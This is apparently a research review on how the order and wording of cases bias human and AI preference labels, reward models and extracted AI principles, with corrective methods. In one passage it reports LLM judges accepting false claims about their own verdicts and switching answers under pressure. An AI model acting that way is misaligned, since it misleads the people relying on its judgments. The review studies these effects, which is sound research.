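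Training the language model can then amplify an error in the reward model. Developers usually reward high scores but penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if training reaches its ideal endpoint, an error of Δr in the gap between two responses multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the small error from balanced positions (0.4 fitted as 0.376) would reduce the odds of A relative to B by about a fifth, while the error of 0.5 from always showing B first would reduce them by a factor of almost 150. Real training probably falls well short of the ideal endpoint, but the comparison shows why the direction of an error matters more than how many labels it affects.

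### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Wu provides the most detailed evidence on how unreliable labels affect reward models. The study's three parts cover human annotators, LLM judges and reward models, and all use Anthropic's public dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

In the first part, the choice-blindness experiment, 50 people missed 91% of the 200 swaps between their chosen and rejected responses, and 39 of them missed all four of their swaps. Participants' justifications suggest that they had not simply adopted the new choice. Only 21% of the justifications clearly drew on the swapped-in response, while 35% drew on the one the person had actually chosen, and most of the rest were too vague to trace to either. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is a more direct sign of unreliable labels than the missed swaps.

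The second part tested 15 LLM judges on 200 pairs. Each judge chose a response and explained why, and Wu then calmly told it that it had chosen the other one. Nine judges accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some judges seem to have relied on their written explanation to notice that the claim was false. When Wu had the judges give only a label, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the claim, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six judges still almost always objected.

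Open pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but said the other response was much better, the typical judge changed its verdict 91% of the time. A pipeline that records a judge's first answer and ends the conversation avoids both problems, so these results mainly apply to setups where a judge discusses or revises its verdicts.

In the third part, Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) on about 161,000 comparisons, after randomly flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Wu then measured each model's reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in about 8,600 test pairs. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's margin halved at 33%.

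Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model prefers the same response as the annotator, changed much less. For DeBERTa, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, and 4.5 with 30%. Wu concludes that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. This is fair at 10%, but the loss at 30% is roughly a quarter of what the model had learned, since its starting accuracy was only about 17 points above chance. The halved margin is also less alarming than it sounds, because the Bradley–Terry formula implies that random flips shrink the score gaps even if they leave the ranking unchanged.

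The change in the models' preferences is more worrying. With 10% of labels flipped, the DeBERTa model preferred a different response from the clean model on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flipped, on 20%. Some of this difference would probably also appear between two clean models trained with different random seeds. The flipped labels also made reward depend more on length, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

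Which labels were flipped also mattered. Wu separately flipped the 30% of labels on pairs with the largest score gaps and the 30% on pairs with the smallest. Flipping the clearest pairs changed 23% of DeBERTa's preferences, while flipping the closest pairs changed 40%, almost as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44%). This is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair pulls the scores more strongly during training, but both models showed the same pattern. If it holds up, it is a problem for value learning, because order and wording probably influence close calls most.

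Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the clean model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as it had more responses to choose from, even when the clean model's scores for those picks did not improve.

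Wu flipped these labels deliberately, so the study bounds the damage from order effects rather than measuring it. If order changed 10% of labels at random, we could expect a model like DeBERTa to lose about one point of accuracy. The bound applies only to random changes. Systematic changes at the same rate can do more harm, as the example in which B always comes first shows. Accuracy is also a poor check for systematic errors. If the test labels were collected with the same order and wording as the training labels, a reward model that has learned the bias will score better than one that hasn't.

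Kern and colleagues' tweet experiment comes closer to measuring the effect on reward models, because real annotators labeled the tweets under different layouts. However, the researchers trained classifiers, not reward models.

### Correcting AI labels with human ones

Several statistical papers from 2026 try to remove systematic errors from AI labels. The simplest approach adds terms for known biases to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for position and for a judge's preference for particular models. A more general approach doesn't require identifying the bias first, and uses a small set of comparisons labeled by both people and the AI judge to estimate how the two differ.

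For example, suppose an AI judge prefers the more cautious response in 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs that people have also labeled, the AI judge prefers it 61% of the time and people 50%. The developer subtracts the 11-point difference from the 60%, which leaves 49%. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the training loss:

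corrected loss = loss on the AI-labeled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels, both on the shared pairs)

They tested it by training a small language model for dialogue. In the main test, they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored a fifth of all labels to their original values and used those as the human labels. In the second test, a weak AI judge labeled the responses and a stronger one stood in for people. The table shows how often the trained model's responses won. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the two tests used different evaluators.

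| Source of errors | No correction | Corrected | All labels correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | 55% | 67% | 68% |
| Weak AI judge | 72% | 79% | 84% |

The correction closed about 90% of the gap with random flips and about 60% with the weak judge. The weak-judge result is more relevant to order and wording because a judge's mistakes are less random. Xia and colleagues did not compare their method with training on the human labels alone, so it is unclear how much the corrected AI labels contributed.

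The correction works only if the pairs that people label resemble the rest, or at least cover the same kinds of responses so that the developer can reweight them. If people label only everyday requests, the correction can't account for the AI judge's errors on moral dilemmas. Xia and colleagues' guarantees also assume that the AI judge and people don't disagree too often, and their DPO version assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

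Even when these assumptions hold, the number of human labels limits how precise the correction can be. If people and the AI judge disagree on a quarter of the 500 shared pairs, the estimated 11-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, and more AI labels won't reduce it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, prove a general version of this limit and propose correcting only part of the bias when human labels are scarce. The share to correct is approximately:

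B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the AI labels' bias, n is the number of human labels, and S measures how much random error each human label contributes. If B² equals S/n, the method corrects only half the bias, because correcting more would add more random error than the bias it removed. A developer who uses this method to improve overall accuracy may therefore knowingly leave a small bias in the reward model.

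Cai and colleagues correct LLM judges for position bias and then adjust them toward human preferences. For order and wording, the most important assumption in this method is that the human labels are right. The method includes a position term for each LLM judge but none for people. If people and an LLM judge both saw B first and favored it equally for that reason, their labels would agree, the estimated bias would be zero, and any preference reversed by the bias would stay reversed. If the LLM judge saw every pair in both orders but people always saw B first, the correction would introduce an error by moving the LLM judge's labels toward the human position bias.

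## What order and wording do to extracted principles

A list of principles is easier to inspect than a reward model's scores because anyone can read it. But a list extracted from judgments inherits any effect that order or wording had on those judgments. The extraction also uses a language model at several points, and each prompt to that model has its own order and wording.

### Inverse Constitutional AI step by step

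Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat principle extraction as a kind of compression. They look for the short list of principles that best lets a language model reproduce the original labels:

maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)) over lists c of at most n principles

Here p_o stands for the original labels, and p_M(c) for the labels that a model M gives when told to follow list c. Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match. The algorithm searches for a good list in five steps:

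1. **Generate.** A language model sees a comparison, including which response won, and proposes rules that could explain the choice, such as selecting the more polite response.
2. **Cluster.** The algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one rule from each group at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies the remaining rules to every comparison. For each rule, it answers which response the rule favors or that the rule isn't relevant.
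5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that are rarely relevant or that hurt agreement, ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n (usually five).

When Findeis and colleagues replaced the last two steps with random selection, agreement on one artificial dataset fell from 87% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve.

### Where order and wording can enter

Order and wording most obviously affect extracted principles by changing the labels. When a label flips on a comparison where a rule is relevant, a correct answer becomes incorrect or the reverse, so the rule's net score (correct minus incorrect answers) moves by two. In Chatbot Arena, a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, a rule favoring "overly lengthy" responses was relevant to 97% of comparisons and correct on 57% of those, for a net score of about 14 per 100 comparisons. If order or wording flipped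 seven more labels per 100 against long responses, the score would fall to zero and the rule would drop off the list.

The wording of the prompts that generate the rules can also affect which principles are extracted. Findeis and colleagues used two prompts. With one, they asked the model why the annotator might have chosen the winning response. With the other, they told it that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asked for rules that name a bad trait. They used both because a single prompt rarely produced both positive and negative rules. When they asked for just one rule with a neutral prompt, agreement on an artificial dataset with reversed labels fell from 84% to 63%. However, this change also reduced the number of rules, and results varied so much between the six runs that the drop could be due to chance.

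The negative prompt probably explains an odd result on AlpacaEval, a dataset of ordinary human preferences. Three of the six constitutions extracted from the dataset contained rules favoring verbose or redundant responses, and in two of the three constitutions that Findeis and colleagues print, the top rule was to select the response with redundant information. A neutral prompt might have described the same responses as thorough. Both descriptions could fit the labels equally well, but a developer would probably delete a rule favoring "redundant" responses and keep one favoring "thorough" responses.

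Later steps can discard a badly worded rule but can't rewrite it, so Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, call the generation step a bottleneck. One rule in their test runs favored responses that engaged with the user's interest in a particular hot sauce. They changed the prompt to ask for more general rules, and kept the most typical rule from each group instead of a random one. Agreement rose from 71% to 74% on one dataset but did not change on a harder one.

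The order of the cases matters less in the generation step, because by default the model sees each comparison separately. Other methods have the model read cases in sequence and build a list as it goes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, tried this on 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave. The model's categories were useful at first, but became too broad or redundant as it read more answers, and it rarely corrected them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did not test a different order, but a list that depends heavily on early answers would probably change if other answers came first.

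In the testing step, the model judges several rules in one prompt, so its answer on one rule could influence its answer on the next. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they expect it to be smaller for comparisons than for ratings and consider their results reliable enough. They did not report a separate test for it. Xie and Alanwar's batching experiment gives some reason for concern, but it grouped cases instead of rules, so the effect here could be larger or smaller.

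### Why high agreement cannot reveal biased labels

The algorithm treats the original labels as correct, so it cannot distinguish a bias from a value. Suppose annotators compare a cautious answer with a direct one 100 times. Under neutral instructions they would prefer the cautious answer 45 times, but the actual instructions emphasize harm and raise this to 55. The best simple rule then changes from preferring directness to preferring caution. Each rule reproduces 55 of the 100 labels it was chosen to fit, so the agreement rate is the same even though the rules are opposites. As with reward models, testing on new comparisons doesn't reveal the bias if the annotators had the same instructions.

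Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract constitutions from AlpacaEval, then reversed every label and repeated the extraction. The algorithm did almost as well with the reversed labels. When each set of constitutions was tested on held-out comparisons with the same kind of labels it was extracted from, agreement was 68% for the original labels and 66% for the reversed ones.

A developer would notice if the labels were completely reversed. The constitutions extracted from reversed labels contained rules such as favoring nonsensical logic, and GPT-4o without a constitution agreed with only 27% of those labels. A shift caused by order or wording would be harder to notice, because the resulting rule would look like a reasonable view that some people hold.

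Findeis and colleagues also warn that a rule can fit the labels without being the annotators' reason for them. Several different constitutions may fit equally well, which makes it hard to tell whether order changed a constitution. Their six AlpacaEval runs used different random samples of 65 labels, and the best and worst of the resulting constitutions shared only one of their five rules. A developer who extracted one constitution from each case order and found that they differed could conclude little without also comparing constitutions from two samples with the same order.

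Measuring how much constitutions differ is also difficult. Henneking and Beger had a language model rate the similarity of constitutions from 1 to 10. A constitution compared with itself scored only 5.8 on average, while their extracted constitutions scored 5.0 to 5.4 against the true one.

### The same principles, different verdicts

Even a fixed list of principles doesn't fully determine a system's judgments. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, June 2026), which shares two authors with the original method, divides the process into three roles. A *discoverer* proposes principles, an *annotator* decides which response each principle favors, and an *executor* combines the principles into a final verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and picks a response. The list contains no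 rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

Clifford and colleagues tested two ways of applying the same principles to new comparisons: an LLM judge and a simple majority vote of the principles. Averaged across three datasets and six models, the two methods agreed on 73% of comparisons. Their average accuracy was similar, at 64.5% for the LLM judge and 60.7% for the majority vote, so they didn't disagree just because one was much worse. Filtering out weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones raised average agreement to 78%.

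The annotator matters too. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about 73% of the time on which response it favored. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself 81% of the time, even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable. Clifford and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between models comes from different readings of the principles. But the roughly 19% inconsistency within a single model could account for roughly 70% of the disagreement between models, leaving about eight percentage points for differences in interpretation.

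Clifford and colleagues swapped responses A and B in the data to reduce position effects. The swap doesn't change the order of the original cases, so any carryover between them stays in the labels. It also doesn't change the order of the principles or affect their discovery prompt, which always shows the preferred response first.

Whether the order of the principles matters depends on the executor. A majority vote gives the same verdict in any order. Clifford and colleagues also tested a priority vote, in which the most accurate relevant principle alone determines the verdict, so a small change in the ranking can reverse it. The two methods gave different verdicts on about 17% of comparisons. An LLM judge's sensitivity to order could be anywhere between that of the two methods, and it might also give more weight to the principles it reads first.

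Clifford and colleagues' results also confirm that very different constitutions can fit the same data. From the PRISM feedback data, DeepSeek v3.1 extracted principles about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini extracted principles about practical advice and inviting the user to elaborate. An LLM judge agreed with the original labels 65.7% of the time using DeepSeek's principles and 66.0% of the time using GPT-4o-mini's.

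### How a threshold can turn a shift into a different principle

No published experiment appears to have extracted constitutions from the same cases in different orders, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 trolley data can show what might happen. Suppose that if at least 60% of respondents (an illustrative threshold) rate Push or Drop worse than Switch, a developer infers that people think harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. The table covers only the respondents counted in the study's comparison. Those who didn't rate Push or Drop worse rated the two acts equally.

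| Act compared with Switch | Rated it worse, Switch first | Rated it worse, Switch second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 76% | 55% |
| Drop | 54% | 30% |

With Push, the developer would adopt the principle if Switch came first and reject it if Push came first. Any threshold between 55% and 76% would give this result. With Drop, the developer would reject the principle in both orders at a 60% threshold, but at 50% the decision would again depend on the order. The result for Push is less certain than it looks, because with roughly 350 people per order, the 55% has a margin of error of about five points.

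The format of the question would also matter. If respondents had to say which act was worse, and those who rated Push and Switch equally chose at random, 88% would pick Push when Switch came first and about 78% when Push came first. Both figures are above 60%, so the developer would adopt the principle in either order. Inverse Constitutional AI would probably adopt it too, but the principle's net score per 100 comparisons would be 76 with Switch first and 55 with Push first, and the lower score could keep it off a short list.

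The developer could instead ask people directly whether they accept the principle, but their answers can differ from what their judgments about cases imply. Among specialists and other philosophers combined, roughly 61% rated Push or Drop worse than Switch when Switch came first, compared with 47% when it came second. When asked about the principle itself, 59% endorsed it after the first order and 62% after the second. Order changed the share whose ratings implied the principle by about 14 points but hardly changed the share who endorsed it.

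The direct answers also show a weakness of thresholds. With a 60% threshold, the developer would reject the stated principle in the first order and accept it in the second, although a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

An inferred principle may also be the wrong one. The gap between Push and Drop in the table suggests that the shove explains part of the result for Push. A developer who used only Push could easily mistake an objection to physical force for the Doctrine of Double Effect.

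### Principles collected from the public

Another approach is to ask people for principles directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this with 1,002 US adults. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They cast about 38,000 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable ones.

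Huang and colleagues started the process with 21 seed statements about desired behavior or behavior to avoid, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They consider it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, because they were a small share of the 275 statements and mainly the first few voters would have seen more of them. This argument applies better to the votes than to what people wrote. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all that were available, before adding one, so the first contributors had mostly read seeds, and later contributors had read what the first ones wrote. In pilots without seeds, people were often confused and proposed out-of-scope statements, so the seeds clearly influenced what people wrote. The main text does not give the order in which each person saw the statements.

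Huang and colleagues grouped participants into two camps by their votes, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two camps that agreed with it. The cut-off was 0.723, about the score of a statement that 85% of each camp agrees with. They chose it to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and acknowledge that there was no correct value. Since the median score was 0.70, a small shift could plausibly move a statement across the cut-off. If a different wording lowered agreement by the average framing effect that McDonald and colleagues estimated after correcting for publication bias, agreement in each camp would fall from 85% to roughly 79%, and the score from 0.72 to roughly 0.62, below the cut-off.

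The researchers then reworded the winning statements for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This small edit changes a standard that both responses might meet into a comparison between them. The researchers also merged similar statements, so some of the final principles combine ideas that participants voted on separately. Huang and colleagues describe these steps as possible threats to validity.

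OpenAI's public consultation on its Model Spec began with cases. For each prompt, a model wrote three responses to represent different opinions, and GPT-4o wrote a fourth. OpenAI's account does not mention the order of the prompts or the responses. OpenAI looked for possible changes to the Model Spec in two ways, giving a model either large batches of conversations or one conversation at a time. The proposals overlapped substantially, which is weak evidence that grouping cases had little effect, though OpenAI gives no figure for the overlap.

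*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about the same study. Participants always ranked the four responses first. They then rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. People who have just committed to a ranking may favor criteria that justify it, much as Schwitzgebel suspected that some philosophers chose a principle to fit their earlier ratings. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, that the pre-written criteria may have anchored participants' answers.

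The scoring gives those pre-written criteria extra influence. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. About 17 people saw each prompt, but when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. A pre-written criterion that all 17 rated would count about twice as much as an added one with the same average rating. Giving more weight to widely shared views makes sense, but the other participants had no chance to rate the added criteria.

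Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyze answers to a PRISM question that directly asks people to describe the core principles an AI should follow. The question first asks what traits the AI should show, then says that people "can also" name behavior they don't want. This wording may have produced more positive principles than negative ones. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale interpret the answers, which averaged 40 words, as what first came to mind, and think recent news probably influenced them.

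Respondents also used the same word for different principles. Truthfulness was the most popular value, requested by 49% of respondents, but some of them wanted sourced claims, others wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A constitution that simply told a model to be truthful would leave the model to choose among these.

### Positive and negative wording

No study appears to have tested whether a model applies a principle differently when only its wording changes from positive to negative. The closest evidence comes from Findeis and colleagues' search for biases in existing datasets, in which GPT-4o-mini applied the same rules to thousands of comparisons. Three of the rules concern long or repetitive responses.

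| Rule: select the response that... | Relevant, AlpacaEval | Correct when relevant, AlpacaEval | Relevant, Chatbot Arena | Correct when relevant, Chatbot Arena |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 80% | 52% | 97% | 57% |
| is more concise and structured | 99% | 47% | 96% | 43% |
| contains redundant information | 7% | 45% | 13% | 40% |

The first two rules are near opposites, and their accuracies add up to almost exactly 100% on both datasets, as they would if the model always chose opposite responses under the two rules. But on AlpacaEval, the model considered the first rule irrelevant to a fifth of comparisons and the second to almost none, probably because one response can be more concise than another without either being overly long. If so, whether a rule makes a comparison or names a fault matters more than whether it is positive or negative.

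The third rule describes a fault similar to the first rule's, but the model rarely considered it relevant, and the rule was wrong more often than right. An algorithm that ranked rules by net score would keep the first and discard the third. The comparison is only suggestive, because the rules were not designed as matched pairs and a long response is not necessarily redundant.

Models may also resist rules that favor something bad. When Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed labels using constitutions it had extracted itself, but GPT-3.5-Turbo matched only 39% using the same constitutions. This is evidence about the rules' content more than their wording, but it is relevant here because the negative prompt can produce such rules from ordinary labels, as it probably did with redundancy.

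The CoVal data suggest that wording has a smaller effect. Hitzig and colleagues made a short version of their criteria by rewriting every item so that satisfying it counted in a response's favor, then merging similar items and keeping up to four per prompt. For example, a criterion about hinting that poorer people are lazy, which participants had rated negatively, became an instruction not to imply this. The short and full versions still ranked about 90% of pairs of responses the same way. However, the test used only three responses per prompt, and a model had revised one of them specifically to meet the criteria, so many of the comparisons may have been easy.

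Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's constitution, keeping everything else the same. Over half of the public's principles encouraged good behavior, while Anthropic's constitution focused more on discouraging bad behavior. When asked whether murder should be legal, the model trained on the public's principles tended to argue against it, while the other tended to refuse to discuss it. Positive wording might make a model more willing to engage, but the content of the principles could explain the result just as well, because the two constitutions shared only about half of their ideas and the researchers chose prompts that they expected to bring out differences.

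## Ways to reduce the effects, and which shifts to keep

Most remedies for order and wording effects either average judgments over several orders or wordings, or stop one judgment from influencing the next. Others change the judge, by training annotators or altering a model. All of them change the labels, so developers have to ask whether each one removes a bias or just imposes an answer that someone prefers.

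### Averaging over orders and wordings

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the cases separately for each respondent. Survey software can do this automatically, and it turns a bias that everyone shares into differences between respondents, which partly cancel out. Collecting more labels without shuffling works much less well, as Mathur and colleagues' translation data showed. But shuffling spreads carryover across the cases without removing it. In a shuffled batch of 50 cases, only about one respondent in 50 sees any given case first, so earlier cases can still influence nearly all the judgments of it.

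A developer can cancel position bias by averaging the verdicts from both orders, which doubles the number of calls to an LLM judge but requires no extra human labels. When a judge's two verdicts conflict, recording a tie seems safer than dropping the pair, because dropping such pairs would mostly remove close calls, where the developer may most need guidance.

Pooling several wordings takes more work, because someone has to write them and check that they mean the same thing. It is most useful when nobody knows which way a wording shifts answers, which can be hard to guess. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions about social groups. In multiple-choice questions, the models relied on stereotypes about twice as much when the wording was negative. In open-ended requests the pattern reversed, and the models gave harmful responses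 to an average of 5.3% of positively worded requests and 2.5% of negatively worded ones.

A pooled average can also hide the problem. In another of their tests, models made yes-or-no decisions about people, and a score above zero meant a model favored non-binary people over men. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.22 under positive wording and −0.25 under negative wording. The average is almost zero, although the model treated the two groups differently under both wordings.

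### The pooled-average problem

The same problem arises with case order. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, Switch had an average badness of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so a balanced design gives 3.7. Half of the respondents behind that average judged Switch with nothing to compare it to, and half had just judged Push or Drop. Any given respondent may not have a settled view near 3.7, and the developer can change the average by changing how many respondents see Switch first. It would be 3.45 if three-quarters did and 3.95 if only a quarter did.

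Shuffling a longer batch unintentionally changes the share of respondents who see Switch after a case like Push. If the batch contains five such cases, five-sixths of respondents see Switch after at least one of them. If the carryover lasted at full strength, the average rating for Switch would be 4.03, just on the bad side of neutral.

Counterbalancing doesn't always give the right difference between two cases, either. With half of respondents seeing each order, the pooled gap between Push and Switch is:

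pooled gap = (F_Push − F_Switch) + ½ × (c_Push − c_Switch)

F is a case's average rating when it comes first, and c is how much that rating changes when the case comes second. The error disappears only if c is the same for both cases, for example if people become half a point harsher on whatever they judge second. In this study, c was about −0.3 for Push and +1.0 for Switch, so averaging over both orders shrinks the gap. Even carryover effects of equal size wouldn't cancel if they moved the two ratings toward each other.

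A developer should therefore report both 3.2 and 4.2, and give a reason for using one, the other or a mixture. If the system will mostly handle requests one at a time, judgments of cases seen alone seem closer to how it will be used. If it has to apply one policy to many similar cases, judgments made with other cases in mind may be more suitable.

### Isolating judgments, or showing cases together

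Starting a new conversation for each case prevents carryover in a model's judgments, but the developer has to send the instructions again each time. If the instructions take 500 tokens and each case takes 100, then 25 cases take 3,000 tokens in one prompt and 15,000 in separate prompts, although reusing stored computations for the repeated text can reduce the extra processing. Shuffling the cases is not a substitute, since Xie and Alanwar found that even a majority vote over many random batches sometimes differed from the model's verdict on the item alone.

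People can't start afresh on each case, so the nearest equivalent is to keep only each respondent's first judgment. Getting 15 labels on each of 50 cases then takes 750 people, instead of the 15 needed if everyone judges the whole batch. A smaller study could collect first judgments on a few important cases and check whether they differ from judgments made later in a batch. Workers may also still be learning to use the rating scale when they make their first judgment. Practice cases would help with that, but they would also influence the first real judgment.

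Showing all the cases on one screen lets people compare them before they answer. This works only for a handful of cases, and they still appear in order from top to bottom. It makes people more consistent, but that may favor certain principles. For example, in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2017), support for the Doctrine of Double Effect fell when people saw two trolley cases together.

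Barak-Corren and colleagues expected people who see both cases to look for a principle they can easily state and defend. Earlier research found that most people could not explain why they judged the footbridge and trolley cases differently. Showing cases together may therefore favor principles that are easy to put into words, whether or not they are better.

Their example of two job offers raises the same question outside trolley problems. One job pays you and similar candidates $75,000 each, while the other pays you $85,000 and them $95,000. People tend to rate the equal offer higher when they see one offer at a time, but prefer the higher salary when they see both. The shift alone isn't enough to determine whether seeing both offers corrects for envy or makes people neglect fairness.

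### Training annotators to fit the model

Every method of learning from preferences assumes a rule for how people turn their values into choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow the assumed rule more closely. Participants learned how a delivery vehicle gains and loses points on a grid, then compared pairs of short paths. Under the *partial return* rule, people prefer the path that earns more points, while under the *regret* rule they prefer the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. The two rules can favor different paths, for instance when one path collects a coin while heading away from the goal.

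The researchers compared each group with a control group and learned a reward function from each group's choices.

| What the researchers changed | Intended rule | Did choices fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward function better? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showed each path's points or regret | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on the same task | Partial return | Yes | No |
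| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on a different task | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who already knew the correct reward function wouldn't need to learn it. Rewording the question is much more practical. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

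However, the effect of a new wording is hard to predict. In a version of the task with random teleportation, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about a path's expected outcome. The question did not shift choices significantly toward the expected-outcome rule, but it did shift them significantly toward the regret rule.

This rewording experiment comes closer than Kern and colleagues' tweet study to showing that wording can change a reward model, because the researchers learned a reward function from the answers to each question. But only nine or ten people answered each question, and the significance tests compared individual choices rather than people. The researchers also judged improvements in the reward functions by looking at performance curves, without a formal test. The questions also differ in meaning, so any difference between their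 results is not strictly a framing effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible on the grid, where they taught people the points and could check whether the learned reward function led to good driving. Moral questions have no comparable set of correct answers to check against. Annotators who learned to add up outcomes would give trolley verdicts that fit a sum-of-outcomes model better, but those verdicts would also be more utilitarian.

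It may be better to change the assumed rule to fit people. In the experiment with a different task, untrained people followed the regret rule more closely than trained people followed the partial return rule.

### Making models less sensitive to framing

Lim and colleagues also propose having the model answer a question, rewrite it with the opposite wording, write a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its answer. This takes four calls instead of one. On the multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, this method reduced the gap between positive and negative wordings by 92% on average. Other prompting methods often lowered the average bias but left much of the gap on the other two tests.

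The correct answer to all of these questions was "Unknown", so a model that always gave that answer would have no bias and no gap. We therefore can't tell from the 92% figure whether the model ignores wording or has just become more cautious.

Progress on the open-ended requests was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses fell from 6.3% to about 2.6% under positive wording and from 3.2% to about 0.9% under negative wording. The gap between the two rates nearly halved, but the ratio of the positive-wording rate to the negative-wording rate rose from about two to almost three.

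In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's internal activity. They built a set of 24,070 scenarios about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between roles, and included a copy of each with the option labels swapped to reduce position bias. They then rewrote the scenarios or options to highlight different values, stress short-term or long-term consequences, or describe an option more vividly.

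VALIGN starts by asking the model which values it uses to make decisions and recording its internal activity. It adds the resulting pattern back whenever the model makes a decision, and removes the patterns that vary most with time frame and vividness. It also tells the model to rely on its core values. VALIGN requires access to the model's internals.

| Model | Decisions changed by framing | When told to be objective | With VALIGN |
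| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that simple prompts make models more sensitive to framing. But each scenario has only two options, so random answers would also differ between framings half the time. The instruction to be objective may have disrupted the models' answers in general, rather than making them more sensitive to framing.

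VALIGN makes decisions more stable, but some of the sensitivity it removes may not have been bias. Rewordings that highlight different values had the largest effect, changing 36–47% of decisions compared with 18–22% for plain paraphrases, but they are also the least obviously equivalent in meaning. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes either a post that is unsafe for people or a contested idea that raises an open debate. A careful judge might reasonably treat those as different posts. Vivid wording, which changes the meaning less, had no more effect than paraphrasing.

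A model can also be stable because it always gives the same answer. One that always chose the first option would never change its decision, and steering a model toward its stated values could make it give mostly one kind of answer. A developer who uses such a method should also check how often it changes the model's verdicts on the original wording, and whether people agree with those changes.

### Learning or anchoring

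These remedies are improvements only if the shifts they remove are errors. If people learn something from Push that is relevant to Switch, 4.2 is the better-informed rating, and keeping only first judgments discards what they learned.

The best argument for this view comes from reflective equilibrium, a method in ethics of adjusting judgments about cases and general principles until they fit together. Anyone who uses this method should expect to change their mind as they consider new cases. For example, Push makes it obvious that the plan kills someone who was in no danger. This is also true of Switch, but easy to overlook there. Horne and Livengood add, in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017), that if sensitivity to order made a judgment unreliable, we would also have to distrust deliberation, testimony, memory and perception.

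The best argument for anchoring over learning is that the Push case contains the same lesson whether it comes first or second. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) describes order independence as an implication of Bayesian reasoning, so people who learn from the same evidence should reach the same view regardless of order. Two other findings also count against learning. Philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect shifted as much as other participants, and enforced reflection didn't shrink the effect.

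The ratings of Switch can't settle this, because the people who gave it 3.2 had not yet read Push. Researchers would need to ask them to rate Switch again after reading Push. The table shows this test and three others.

| Test | Expected result if people learned | Expected result if the first case anchored them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone rates Switch again after judging both cases | People who started with Switch move toward 4.2 | The two groups stay about a point apart |
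| People rate Switch alone several weeks later | Those who saw Push still rate it worse than people who never saw Push | The difference fades |
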